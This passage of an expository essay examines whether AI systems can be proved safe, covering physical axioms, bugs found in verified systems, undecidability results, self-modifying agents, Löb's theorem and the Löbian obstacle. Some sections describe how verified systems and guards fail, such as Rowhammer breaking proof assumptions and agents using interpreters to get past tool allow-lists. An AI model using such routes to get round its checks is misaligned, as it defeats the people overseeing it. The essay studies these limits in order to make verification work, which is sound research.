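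Dickson argues that a proof is about symbols, which correspond only approximately to the world. His example is the Perseverance rover, whose engineers used formal verification to look for design errors in the computer system that helped it land on Mars in 2021. The verification covered every permitted input to the system, but it did not guarantee a safe landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes only about 20% of the risk to software.

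Omohundro agrees that proofs can't prevent physical failures. He wants to put limits on their probability, design systems so that failures do less damage, and make it harder for an adversary to cause them. Dickson doubts that such a limit would help much against the worst dangers unless it were very close to zero. A limit of 1% on how often a DNA synthesis machine makes a dangerous pathogen, for example, would reassure few people.

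The DNA machine is also Dickson's main example of something too complex to model. He argues that proving it never makes anything harmful would require predicting what any given sequence could do to a human body. One of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus can affect it for years.

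Omohundro proposes proving something easier that doesn't require simulating a human body. The machine could be built to make a sequence only if an authority had judged it safe and digitally signed it. If somebody tampered with the machine, its hardware would detect this and erase the secret keys it needs to operate.

I think this answers Dickson's objection to proofs about such machines, but the new property is weaker than the original. The proof would show that the machine makes only approved sequences, and the authority could still approve a dangerous one by mistake.

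Dickson next objects that even a perfect model needs measurements to start from. In 2024, researchers published a map of a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map included about 57,000 cells and took up 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this point. They note that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is poisonous, because the answer also depends on the state of human cells.

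This is a strong objection to proofs that require an exact simulation, but many proofs need only a range. The guard for the outdoor tank doesn't need an exact rainfall forecast, as long as the rainfall stays within the limit. For bodies and minds, it is hard to find a range wide enough to be true but still narrow enough to prove anything useful.

Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a proof applies to the machine they are using. The wiring might differ from the design, or somebody might have added a back door. With a chatbot, the user can't see which program is answering. Omohundro proposes hardware that keeps trustworthy records of how each component was made and maintained. That would help, but buyers would still have to trust that hardware. Ammann still lists this among the programme's open problems, so Dickson's objection seems to hold.

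The two also disagreed about how much AI would help. Omohundro expected language models to become good at proving theorems very soon, and the recent results with Lean and Rocq suggest that he was largely right. Dickson had already accepted that AI would probably help with proofs, but he doubted that it would soon help as much with modelling and measurement, and progress in theorem proving doesn't show whether it will.

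Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a proof of any statement that holds in every situation where the axioms hold. Omohundro overstates the theorem when he claims that any safety property a system really has must therefore have a formal proof. Suppose the original tank stands in a desert where it never rains. The tank is safe, but if the axioms leave open whether it rains, they also fit a tank in a wet country that overflows, so safety can't be proved from them. To prove the tank safe, somebody has to add the lack of rain as another axiom and have a good reason to believe it.

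### Where verified systems have failed

If assumptions are the weak point of a proof, most faults in verified systems should lie outside the verified parts. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for such faults by reading and testing the code of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems in which several computers cooperate by sending messages.

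They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the systems to the network, the disk and the operating system, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results. In Chapar, for example, receiving the same message twice could leave the data inconsistent. They also searched specifically for mistakes in the verified protocols, the rules the computers follow to cooperate, and found none.

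Xuejun Yang and colleagues had found something similar for compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They wrote a tool called Csmith to generate random programs, then compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without any warning.

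Yang and colleagues tested the verified compiler CompCert and found that the bugs that made it generate wrong code were in parts that had no proof. After its developers fixed these, testing that used about six years of processor time found no more wrong code. Yang and colleagues also found a fault in CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. The model left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert could generate an instruction that the processor didn't have. The program that processed CompCert's output rejected the instruction, so the mistake did no harm.

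These studies are fairly old and cover only four verified systems. But the more recent attack on the compression library verified in Lean fits the same pattern, because both bugs found were in unverified code. In a project by the American defence research agency DARPA that Ammann cites, verified components, including seL4, also withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, one of them a crewed helicopter.

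An attacker can also target the hardware. Most proofs about software assume that memory keeps whatever the program stored in it. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain memory cells repeatedly until the electrical disturbance changes the contents of nearby cells. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have used physical weaknesses like this to break into verified systems. Such attacks can succeed even when the proofs are correct, because they make one of the proofs' assumptions false.

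### Physical assumptions as axioms

Omohundro suggests openly treating well-tested physical assumptions as axioms. Cryptographers already do something similar. Many of their proofs assume the existence of *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but extremely hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, so cryptographers state this as an assumption and prove what follows.

Physicists rely on unproved assumptions too. To derive how a gas behaves, they often assume that the velocities of two molecules are unrelated just before they collide. Omohundro would add assumptions like this to the formal model of a system. He warns that an adversary with fine enough control over matter might be able to make them false, though he thinks this unlikely. He would also like a precise estimate of the probability that each assumption is true, but doubts that philosophers have worked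 out what such an estimate would mean.

I think the proposal is sensible even without the probabilities. If a hundred proofs rely on the same stated assumption, researchers can concentrate on testing it, and if it turns out to be false, they know which proofs to stop trusting. If each proof contains its own unstated version, researchers who find a failure in one may learn nothing about the rest.

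An ordinary observation can show that a physical axiom is false. If the tank's owner puts out a rain gauge and it collects two units in one step, the axiom about rain is wrong. A system can also make such checks while it runs. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that self-driving cars monitor whether conditions still match the world model, and switch to a backup system if they don't. The warning has to come early enough to act on, because a rain gauge won't prevent an overflow if the tank is already full when the cloudburst starts.

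Observations can also support an axiom, but only for conditions like those in which they were made. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while a better theoretical understanding later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. That is good evidence for the theory when engineers are trying to build safe bridges, but much weaker evidence that the design rules would stop an engineer who wanted the bridge to fall, because such an engineer would look for weaknesses the rules had missed. Rowhammer is a weakness of this kind in memory chips, which can work well in ordinary use but fail when a program reads them in an unusual pattern. A capable AI agent could search for such patterns, so the tests of a physical axiom have to include deliberate attempts to make it false.

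The assumption about one-way functions is mathematical, but people test it in a similar way, by trying to reverse particular functions. A fast method for reversing a function would show that it isn't one-way. No instrument can test an axiom about infinite sets, but deriving a contradiction from it would refute it.

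## Does undecidability rule out proofs of safety?

Even if every assumption about the world is true, somebody still has to find the proof. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no tool can correctly determine, for every program, whether an agent running it could ever do a given bad thing. Several recent papers conclude from results like his that nobody can prove an advanced AI system safe. The theorems are correct, but they apply to methods that must work for all programs, and a proof of safety only has to work for one.

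### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program *halts* on an input if it eventually stops. The *halting problem* is to determine, in a finite time, whether any given program halts on any given input. The programs may use unlimited time and memory. Turing proved that no program can solve this problem.

Suppose a program D could correctly decide whether any program halts on any given input. We could then write a program G that takes the text of a program and uses D to check whether that program halts when given its own text. G runs forever if D outputs yes and stops if D outputs no. When G is given its own text, it does the opposite of what D outputs, so D is wrong about G either way.

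Rice's theorem extends this to almost any question about what programs compute. Two programs compute the same function if they halt on the same inputs and give the same outputs. Let C be a set of programs such that whenever two programs compute the same function, C contains both or neither. If C contains some programs but not all, then no program can decide, for every program, whether it belongs to C. The theorem covers "does this program ever output 7?" but not "is this program under 100 lines long?", because programs of different lengths can compute the same function.

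An agent can act without ever producing a final output, so its actions need a separate argument. Suppose the bad action is opening a safe. For any program e and input w, we can write an agent that first simulates e on w, without affecting anything outside the simulation, and opens the safe if the simulation halts. This agent opens the safe exactly when e halts on w. A program that could decide whether any given agent ever opens the safe would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Pérez-Acle (2026) gives this proof in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* and credits the idea to earlier work by Alfonseca and colleagues.

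### One method for all programs

The theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular agent is safe. For a single agent the answer is either yes or no, so one of two programs, "print yes" and "print no", gives the right answer. The difficulty is knowing which one, and a proof can show that. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, are pessimistic about verification in general, but they accept that the safety of one agent is a single proposition that somebody could in principle prove. For the water tank's guard, the proof takes a few lines.

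Some agents are much harder to prove safe. Pérez-Acle describes one that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, a famous unsolved problem, is that there is no such number. The agent is safe exactly when the conjecture is true, so proving the agent safe would prove the conjecture. But an engineer who wants a safe agent has no reason to build this one.

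Hard cases also seem to arise rarely by accident. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% were unsafe, and all of these misbehaved within their first 128 steps. But random programs aren't much like the ones agents write, and an attacker could write hard cases on purpose.

Real computers have finite memory, which makes safety decidable in principle, because one can run a machine until it misbehaves or returns to an earlier state. But this can take far too long. Franco and Gershenson consider an agent that remembers only its last few observations. If it keeps ten whole numbers, each from 0 to 1,000, its memory can be in more than 10³⁰ states, and a verifier that can only watch the agent's choices may have to try them all. Even a verifier that can read the agent's program faces this difficulty in the worst case. Pérez-Acle imagines an agent with a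 time limit that runs the verifier on itself and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. Any verifier that answers well before the time limit is wrong about this agent, so one that is always right must sometimes take about as long as running the agent.

### Can anyone certify an AI that changes itself?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, draws a much stronger conclusion. In this preprint from June 2026, a fixed rule turns each program into its next version. Safety can be any property that depends only on the function a program computes, as long as a program that never answers counts as unsafe. The main theorem has three premises:

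- What the next version computes depends only on what the old version computed.
- The rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.
- The rule doesn't make a program that never answers safe.

The theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the rule preserves its status, meaning that the old and new versions are both safe or both unsafe. This follows from Rice's theorem, because whether the rule preserves a program's status depends only on the function the program computes, and the rule preserves the status of some programs but not others.

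Gumbau Mezquita concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes, and that such a system is narrow AI, not general AI.

A small example shows that this doesn't follow. Suppose a controller reads the level of a water tank and outputs a target level. It is safe if it always outputs a target between 0 and 10. The update rule compares the controller's targets for levels 0 and 1. If they differ, the next version always outputs 99. If they are the same, the next version adds 1 to every target, or outputs 0 where the result would be more than 10.

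This rule meets all three premises. For example, a controller that answers 3 at level 0 and 7 at every other level is safe, but its next version isn't. So no algorithm can decide, for every controller, whether the rule preserves its status. But if the system starts with the controller that always answers 4, the next version always answers 5, the one after that always answers 6, and so on up to 10, then 0, then 1. The system never stops changing, yet a simple induction proves that every version is safe. The theorem doesn't rule out this proof, because the theorem is about all possible controllers and the induction covers only the ones this system will become.

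Gumbau Mezquita could reply that such a system isn't general, since the preprint defines generality partly as unrestricted self-modification. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that a system can fall outside the theorem if it is limited to a fixed set of permitted changes, though it would lose some ability to improve itself. How much it would lose is important, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) similarly argues from Turing's and Gödel's theorems that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. But a laptop's clock is predictable even though the laptop can run any program that fits in its memory.

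### Who verifies the verifier?

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whom Gumbau Mezquita credits with introducing the term "unverifiability" in 2017, makes a different argument, that a proof deserves no more trust than whatever checked it. The checker could be wrong too, so a second checker has to check the first, and a third the second. The chain typically ends with a person, and nobody can verify how a person's mind works. Yampolskiy concludes that confidence in a proof can grow but never reach certainty. He also concludes that AI is unverifiable, and so potentially unsafe, because an AI system can itself act as a verifier.

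The point about certainty is right and doesn't depend on a theorem. It is why the trusted base of a proof includes the proof checker. But it applies equally to proofs in arithmetic, so it doesn't show that AI is especially hard to verify. A checker also doesn't have to be as complicated as what it checks. A small proof checker can check the proofs of an enormous AI, and people can find and fix the checker's bugs, as they did with Lean's kernel.

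Gumbau Mezquita turns the regress into a theorem about a tower of AI systems, each supervising the one below. The theorem assumes that every supervisor is general and self-modifying, on the grounds that a weaker one could inspect only a limited number of the AI's responses and would miss violations in the rest. This is a good argument against relying on tests, but a proof checker doesn't sample responses. The short proof about the tank covers infinitely many possible proposals. If the AI has to supply proofs, its supervisor can be a small program that never changes.

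The regress is harder to stop for axioms, because proving that a theory is sound takes assumptions that the theory itself doesn't contain.

### Designing agents to be provable

Engineers can choose a program that they know how to prove things about, rather than having to verify an arbitrary one. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept Rice's theorem but stress that it concerns arbitrary AI systems. They propose starting with a few components that provably have the desired property, and combining them only in ways that provably preserve it. This yields infinitely many systems with the property, without requiring a method for judging all the others.

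One property they want to build in is halting. A layer of an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations, so it always finishes, and so does any finite stack of layers. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), points out that an agent may not halt, because it calls the network in a loop that may never end. Adding a counter that stops the loop after a set number of steps ensures that the agent halts.

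If a system always halts and its inputs have a fixed size, one can in principle check its answer to every input. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the system might fail this check, and that the check would usually be impractical. An input of only 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, has roughly 10³⁰¹ possible values. They therefore suggest filtering the outputs with a program called a judge, which replaces any output it rejects with one it approves. The judge is a guard much like the tank's, and the main difficulty is again writing down what it should allow.

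Most safety proofs don't depend on the system halting, despite the paper's title. The tank's guard is meant to run for ever, and induction still proves it safe. The filter can judge an answer only once it is finished, but the agent as a whole can keep running. The more useful half of the proposal is building systems from parts that suit a proof.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that finite, halting machines don't solve the problem. We can check one such machine, but Boris Trakhtenbrot published a proof in 1950 that no algorithm can decide, for every specification, whether it holds in all finite configurations. This too rules out only a method for all specifications, and people can still prove that particular ones hold. The tank proof, for example, works for any capacity of 4 units or more, which is infinitely many configurations.

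### Agents that write and run code

Choosing a provable design is harder when an agent writes and runs new programs, because its designers never see most of that code. Franco and Gershenson show why some simple restrictions fail. A list of forbidden programs always misses some dangerous ones, since infinitely many programs behave like any given dangerous program. A list of approved tools fails if it includes an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, because the agent can use it to run a dangerous program supplied as text.

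Requiring a proof with each new program avoids both problems, because no program runs without one. Agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together, as Franco and Gershenson warn, so the proofs have to allow for other programs running at the same time. Suppose two programs each read the 10-unit tank's level and add 3 units if it is at most 7. Either is safe alone, but if both read a level of 7 before either adds anything, they will try to fill the tank to 13.

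However, the verifier will reject some safe programs. Suppose every safe program had a proof that the verifier would accept, and no unsafe program did. Then anyone could decide whether a program is safe by running it while searching through all possible proofs. Eventually, either the program would misbehave or the search would find an acceptable proof. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so some safe programs must have no acceptable proof.

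Pérez-Acle gives eBPF as a working example. Its verifier admits extensions to an operating system's kernel only if it can prove them safe. The number of safe programs a verifier rejects depends partly on how good the verifier is. In Pérez-Acle's experiments, a combination of careful methods certified 98.2% of all 483,641 programs with up to four instructions. A crude rule that rejected any system containing the bad action passed 71.9% of the safe systems with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

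A rejection may matter little, because a different program can often do the same job. Any safe program can be given a guard that blocks the bad action. The guarded version is easy to prove safe, and it behaves exactly like the original, because the original never attempts the bad action. Even the Goldbach agent would pass with a guard on the safe, without anyone having to settle the conjecture.

Blocking bad actions works only if the guard can recognise them in time. It can't enforce a requirement that a program eventually answer every request, since blocking actions can't produce an answer. A secrecy requirement is also difficult to enforce, because detecting a leak may require comparing what the program publishes when the secret is different, and a guard sees only one run. Pérez-Acle proves that for both requirements, no method can confirm compliance for every program that complies, or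 violation for every program that doesn't.

### Undecidability and incompleteness

Undecidability means that no single method can answer every question in some infinite family. Incompleteness means that a particular theory cannot prove some true statement, though another theory may be able to.

Pérez-Acle shows how to construct a safe program that a given verifier can't certify. The program searches for a proof of its own safety that the verifier would accept, and if it finds one, it opens a safe that must stay shut. If there were such a proof, the program would find it and open the safe, and the verifier would have certified an unsafe program. So if the verifier never certifies an unsafe program, the search goes on forever and the safe stays shut. Pérez-Acle wrote such programs for four simple verifiers, and none certified the program written against it.

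Anyone who trusts the verifier can follow this argument and conclude that the program is safe. But the verifier can't accept the argument as a proof, because the argument relies on the verifier never certifying an unsafe program, and the verifier's axioms aren't strong enough to prove that.

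## Why can a verifier not prove its own axioms sound?

To certify Pérez-Acle's program, the verifier would first have to prove that it never certifies an unsafe program. That is a claim about its own axioms, and Gödel showed in 1931 that a theory usually can't prove such claims about itself.

The earlier program that searches through all PA proofs for a contradiction could control a valve that must stay shut. At step n, the program checks whether the nth text in a list of all possible texts is a correct PA proof of 0 = 1. If it is, the program opens the valve. Otherwise it goes on to the next text.

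The valve opens only if PA proves 0 = 1, so "the valve never opens" amounts to Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent. If PA is consistent, the valve is safe, but PA can't prove Con(PA), so a verifier that uses PA's axioms can't certify the program.

PA can prove that the valve stays shut at any single step, by carrying out the same check as the program. But it can't prove the single statement that the valve stays shut at every step. ZFC can, because in ZFC one can define the set of whole numbers, show that PA's axioms are true of it, and show that the rules of inference lead only from truths to truths. If the program searches through ZFC proofs instead, ZFC can't prove that the valve stays shut at every step.

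An engineer could make the valve safe by adding a guard, as with the Goldbach agent. The example still matters because a verifier may need to prove Con(PA), or something stronger, before it can approve another verifier.

### The smallest known example

Programs like this can be quite small. A *Turing machine* is an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, and its number of states measures the length of its program. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, described a machine with 7,910 states whose behaviour ZFC can't settle.

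According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the record had fallen to 432 states by August 2025 and fell four more times in October 2026. It has stood at 215 states since 21 October. Vladimir Reshetnikov found the current machine and used Claude to help formalise the result in Rocq. The machine works like the valve program. It searches all proofs in ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice) and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever and ZFC can't prove that it does. If ZFC is also sound, it can't prove that the machine halts either.

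The smallest Turing machine for which ZFC can't settle whether it halts must have at least six states, because a proof checked in Rocq has settled the question for every machine with up to five. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has conjectured that 20 states are enough. A stronger theory also can't settle the question for every machine, though the machines it fails on may be different. For ZFC with one particular large cardinal axiom added, BusyBeaverWiki lists such a machine with 493 states.

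People built all these machines to be unprovable, so they are not evidence that ordinary programs often are.

### Gödel's second theorem

To state the theorem exactly, we need to describe proofs in arithmetic. We give every formula and every proof a number. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation, so there is an arithmetical formula that is true of numbers m and n exactly when m is the number of a proof in theory T of the formula numbered n. We write □P for "there is a proof of P in T". Con(T) is then the sentence ¬□(0 = 1).

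By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory T does not prove its own consistency, Con(T), if T contains a modest amount of arithmetic and a program can recognise its axioms.

Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, lists three conditions that the usual proof relies on:

- **D1.** If T proves P, then T proves □P.
- **D2.** T proves that if □(P → Q) and □P, then □Q.
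- **D3.** T proves that if □P, then □□P.

D1 holds because T can check any actual proof step by step. D2 holds because one can join two proofs. D3 means T can prove a version of D1 about itself.

These conditions rule out trivial consistency proofs that work by redefining "provable". Grobner gives the example of redefining it to mean "provable, and not the sentence 0 = 1". T can then easily prove that 0 = 1 isn't "provable", but this gives nobody a reason to trust T.

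### Löb's theorem

In 1955, Martin Löb proved a more general result while answering a question from Leon Henkin about sentences that assert their own provability.

*Löb's theorem.* Suppose T contains enough arithmetic for D1 to D3 to hold. If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The formula □P → P means that P is true if the theory T proves it. Löb's theorem shows that T can prove this formula only for sentences P that T already proves.

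The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel's method lets us construct a sentence S that T proves equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". T then proves each of these lines:

1. □P → P. This is the assumption.
2. S ↔ (□S → P), by the construction of S.
3. □S → □(□S → P), from line 2 by D1 and D2.
4. □S → (□□S → □P), from line 3 by D2.
5. □S → □□S, by D3.
6. □S → □P, from lines 4 and 5.
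7. □S → P, from lines 6 and 1.
8. S, from lines 7 and 2, because line 7 is the statement that S is equivalent to.
9. □S, from line 8 by D1.
10. P, from lines 7 and 9.

Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem if we let P be 0 = 1. T can refute 0 = 1, so □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent in T to ¬□(0 = 1), which is Con(T). If T proved Con(T), then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent.

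The ten lines also work when □ means something other than formal provability. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, reads it as "the agent believes". Suppose an agent draws the logical consequences of its beliefs, is aware of what it believes, and can reason about sentences like S. If it also believes, for every P, that if it believes P then P is true, the argument leads it to believe everything. Ahrenbach shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief have this problem once they allow self-reference.

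### Reflection principles

A theory T is sound if every sentence it proves is true. For a theory like PA, this can't be written as one sentence in the theory's own language, because Alfred Tarski proved that the language of arithmetic has no formula that picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. Logicians use a list of axioms instead, in one of two common forms.

*Local reflection* for T consists of all the sentences □P → P, one for each sentence P.

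*Uniform reflection* for T also covers statements about numbers. For each formula F(x), it contains the axiom "for every number n, if T proves F(n), then F(n)".

Local and uniform reflection differ when T proves F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on, each by a separate proof. Local reflection has a separate axiom for each of these sentences, which may not be enough to prove that F holds of every number. With uniform reflection, it is enough to show that T proves every one of the sentences.

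Both principles imply Con(T), because one case of local reflection is □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, a consistent T can prove local reflection only for sentences it already proves.

For any particular number n and sentence P, T can prove a weaker principle, "if n is the number of a proof of P, then P". *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) calls this explicit reflection and credits Gödel with noticing it. If n is the number of a proof of P, then T proves P, and so proves the implication. If it isn't, T can check that the first half of the implication is false, which also proves the implication.

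A verifier can check a proof it already has, but it has difficulty when it must approve in advance whatever some other proof will lead to.

### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to AI agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They consider a parent agent, A1, that could build a successor, A0. Each agent acts only if it can prove that its action achieves the goal. Building A0 is an action, so A1 must first prove that building A0 achieves the goal.

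Here is a simplified version of one of their examples. The goal is for two registers, or slots in a computer's memory, to hold numbers that add up to 8 and multiply to 12. The numbers are 2 and 6. A1 could work this out itself, but suppose it tries to delegate the job to A0. Both agents use PA, and A0 writes x and y into the registers only if it has a PA proof that x + y = 8 and xy = 12.

Before building A0, A1 has to rule out all the wrong answers, such as 3 and 5, which have the right sum but a product of 15 instead of 12. A1 can easily prove that 3 × 5 is not 12, but it also has to prove that A0 will never find a PA proof that 3 × 5 = 12.

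If PA proved that 3 × 5 = 12, it would be inconsistent, because it also proves that 3 × 5 = 15. And if PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that 3 × 5 = 12. A1 would therefore have to prove Con(PA), which it can't do if PA is consistent. So it can't approve A0, even though A0 would never write the wrong numbers.

In such an easy case, A1 could write 2 and 6 itself, or it could build a successor that adds and multiplies the numbers before writing them, instead of looking for a proof. The obstacle matters for harder tasks, where A1 can't work out in advance what A0 should do and A0 will have to rely on a proof alone.

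In general, A1 would like to argue as follows. Let T0 be the theory that A0 uses.

1. A0 performs an action b only if T0 proves that b achieves the goal.
2. If T0 proves that b achieves the goal, then b does achieve the goal.
3. Therefore, whatever A0 does achieves the goal.

A1 can establish step 1 by reading A0's program. Step 2 is a case of reflection for T0. If A1 also uses T0, by Löb's theorem it can prove step 2 for a particular action only if it can already prove that the action achieves the goal. A1 would need such a proof for every action A0 might take, including actions that don't achieve the goal, and a sound theory can't prove that those do. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes the Löbian obstacle as this inability to trust later agents.

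Giving A0 stronger axioms makes the problem worse. If T0 includes all of A1's axioms and more, then by proving T0 sound, A1 would also prove its own axioms sound, which it cannot do.

### Why the chain of successors ends

A1 can approve A0 if A1 has an extra axiom scheme. Suppose A0 uses PA and A1 uses T1, which is PA plus uniform reflection for PA. Then A1 can prove step 2 for A0. But A0 can't use the same argument to approve another agent that uses PA, because PA doesn't include reflection for itself.

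We can add more layers by letting T2 be T1 plus uniform reflection for T1, T3 be T2 plus uniform reflection for T2, and so on. An agent that uses T3 can approve one that uses T2, which can approve one that uses T1, which can approve one that uses PA. Each generation gives up a layer, so an agent that starts with three layers can have at most three generations of successors in this scheme. An agent that starts with infinitely many layers still runs out, because its first successor has to use some particular Tn, and then only n generations remain.

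It's not clear how much this would matter in practice. The axioms of Tn follow a simple pattern, so an agent could start with a million layers, and its early successors would lose very little that they needed for ordinary work. But if every change to a line of the agent's code counts as a new successor, it could use up a million layers quickly. It is also strange that an agent improving itself in every other way would have to trust less mathematics with each successor.

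The argument applies to agents that act only on proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports that Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that agents who reason with probabilities don't face this obstacle, though he didn't show that they could trust their successors.

An agent cannot avoid losing layers by adopting a single axiom scheme that states the soundness of its whole theory, including the new scheme. Such a scheme can be written, because formulas can refer to themselves, but the theory would then prove □P → P for every P. By Löb's theorem, it would therefore prove every P, including 0 = 1. Any theory at least as strong as PA becomes inconsistent even if the new axiom asserts only the consistency of the theory that includes it.

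### Dan Willard's weak theories

An axiom that asserts its own theory's consistency can be harmless if the theory is weak enough. The logician Dan Willard spent decades working out how weak it has to be. In *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems* (2013), he calls a theory self-justifying if it is consistent and proves its own consistency for some method of proof.

Many of his theories can express "x times y is z" and prove many facts about it, such as that the order of x and y doesn't matter. But they can't prove that such a z exists for every x and y.

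Losing this guarantee makes it much harder to prove that very large numbers exist. Doubling 2 ten times gives 2,048, while squaring it ten times gives a number with 309 digits. Gödel's argument uses numbers to stand for proofs, including proofs about other proofs, and these numbers grow quickly.

How much arithmetic a theory must leave out to prove its own consistency depends on the method of proof. With ordinary proofs, no natural theory can prove its own consistency if it has even the axiom that every number has a next number. Semantic tableaux are a more restrictive method, in which one tries to prove a claim by breaking its negation into parts and refuting them. They don't allow the free use of intermediate results that makes ordinary proofs short. With tableaux, some theories can prove both their own consistency and that any two numbers have a sum. Most theories that prove that any two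 numbers have a product still can't prove their own consistency.

Given a theory A, such as PA, Willard constructs a self-justifying theory that is weak in other ways but proves all of A's theorems of the form "every number has property F", where a finite calculation can check F. Safety properties of a fully described program have this form, because they state that for every number n, the program isn't in a bad state at step n. The constructed theory is consistent if A's axioms are true.

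The theory gets these theorems by assuming them. For each sentence of the right form, it has an axiom that the sentence is true if A proves it. When A is PA, one of these axioms amounts to Con(PA), so the theory can prove that the valve never opens. The theory's own consistency is also an axiom, so its proof is one line long. The real evidence that the theory is consistent is Willard's argument from outside it, which anyone who doubts PA could also doubt.

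The theory's statement of its own consistency also covers only tableau proofs, or a slightly broader class that allows simple intermediate results, so it wouldn't cover a successor that used an ordinary proof checker. A1 also needs to know that A0's conclusions are true, not just consistent. For safety properties, the usual argument from consistency to truth requires retracing a program's run inside the theory, which can take more arithmetic than these theories have. Willard himself describes their knowledge of their own consistency as fragmentary.

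### Artemov's claim that PA proves its own consistency

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, argues that even PA can prove its own consistency if we state consistency differently. He accepts Gödel's theorem but denies that Con(PA) is the right way to express PA's consistency.

David Hilbert launched the search for consistency proofs in the early twentieth century. In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2024) interprets Hilbert as thinking of consistency as an infinite series of claims C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on, where C(n) is the claim that derivation n doesn't end in a contradiction. Con(PA), by contrast, is the single sentence "for every x, C(x)".

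In ordinary arithmetic, the series and the sentence are equivalent. But PA's axioms also hold in some strange structures that contain extra, infinitely large "numbers". If PA is consistent, Con(PA) is false in some of these structures because one of the extra numbers counts as a proof of 0 = 1, even though it corresponds to no real proof. Artemov therefore thinks that Con(PA) is a stronger claim than consistency, and that it is a fallacy to infer from Gödel's theorem that PA can't prove itself consistent.

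He proposes that a proof of the series should have two parts. The first, a *selector*, is a procedure that takes any number n and produces a PA proof of C(n). The second is a single PA proof that the selector always works. Mathematicians already reason like this. For example, to show that PA proves complete induction for every formula, a textbook gives a recipe that turns any formula into a PA proof of complete induction for that formula.

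Artemov's selector works as follows:

1. It takes a derivation and finds how complex its most complex formula is.
2. It writes down a definition of truth that works for formulas up to that complexity. Tarski's theorem rules out a definition for all formulas, but not these limited ones.
3. It proves that the axioms in the derivation are true by this definition, and that each step leads from truths to truths.
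4. Since 0 = 1 isn't true by the definition, the derivation can't end with it.

A proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) shows that this procedure succeeds for every derivation. Artemov (2026) concludes in *Provability of Consistency* that the supposed impossibility of a system proving its own consistency is no longer a barrier, including for AI systems that verify themselves.

When Artemov first presented the idea in 2019, several logicians objected on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics. Chow (2019), in *Forward*, replied that such results were well known. Set theorists, for example, knew that ZF can prove the existence of a model for any finite set of its own axioms. He saw no new philosophical insight in the proposal.

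Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, raised a more serious objection. For any theory T with some basic arithmetic, a theory much weaker than PA can prove that, for every n, T proves that n isn't a T-proof of 0 = 1. This is so whether or not T is consistent. If T is consistent, then n isn't a proof of 0 = 1, and T can prove this by calculation. If T is inconsistent, it proves everything, including that n isn't a proof of 0 = 1. The result therefore holds even when T is PA with 0 = 1 added as an axiom.

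Artemov replied that Heck had misread him, because this claim asserts only that the proofs exist, while Artemov requires an explicit selector. But Grobner later used the same division into cases to construct an explicit selector, which works for any theory with a modest amount of arithmetic, including ZF.

Artemov calls selectors like this gerrymandered. He requires the selector to come from a genuine mathematical argument for consistency, and his own does. He also points out that his opponents use informal judgement too, since they have to decide that Con(PA), and not some trick version of it, expresses consistency.

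That is a fair reply for human mathematicians, who can tell a real argument from a trick. It doesn't help a verifier that only checks formal proofs, because both selectors pass the check. Also, if a sound theory proves Con(W), then W is consistent. But Heck's argument lets a sound theory prove the other statement of consistency even when W is inconsistent, so that proof alone is no reason to trust W.

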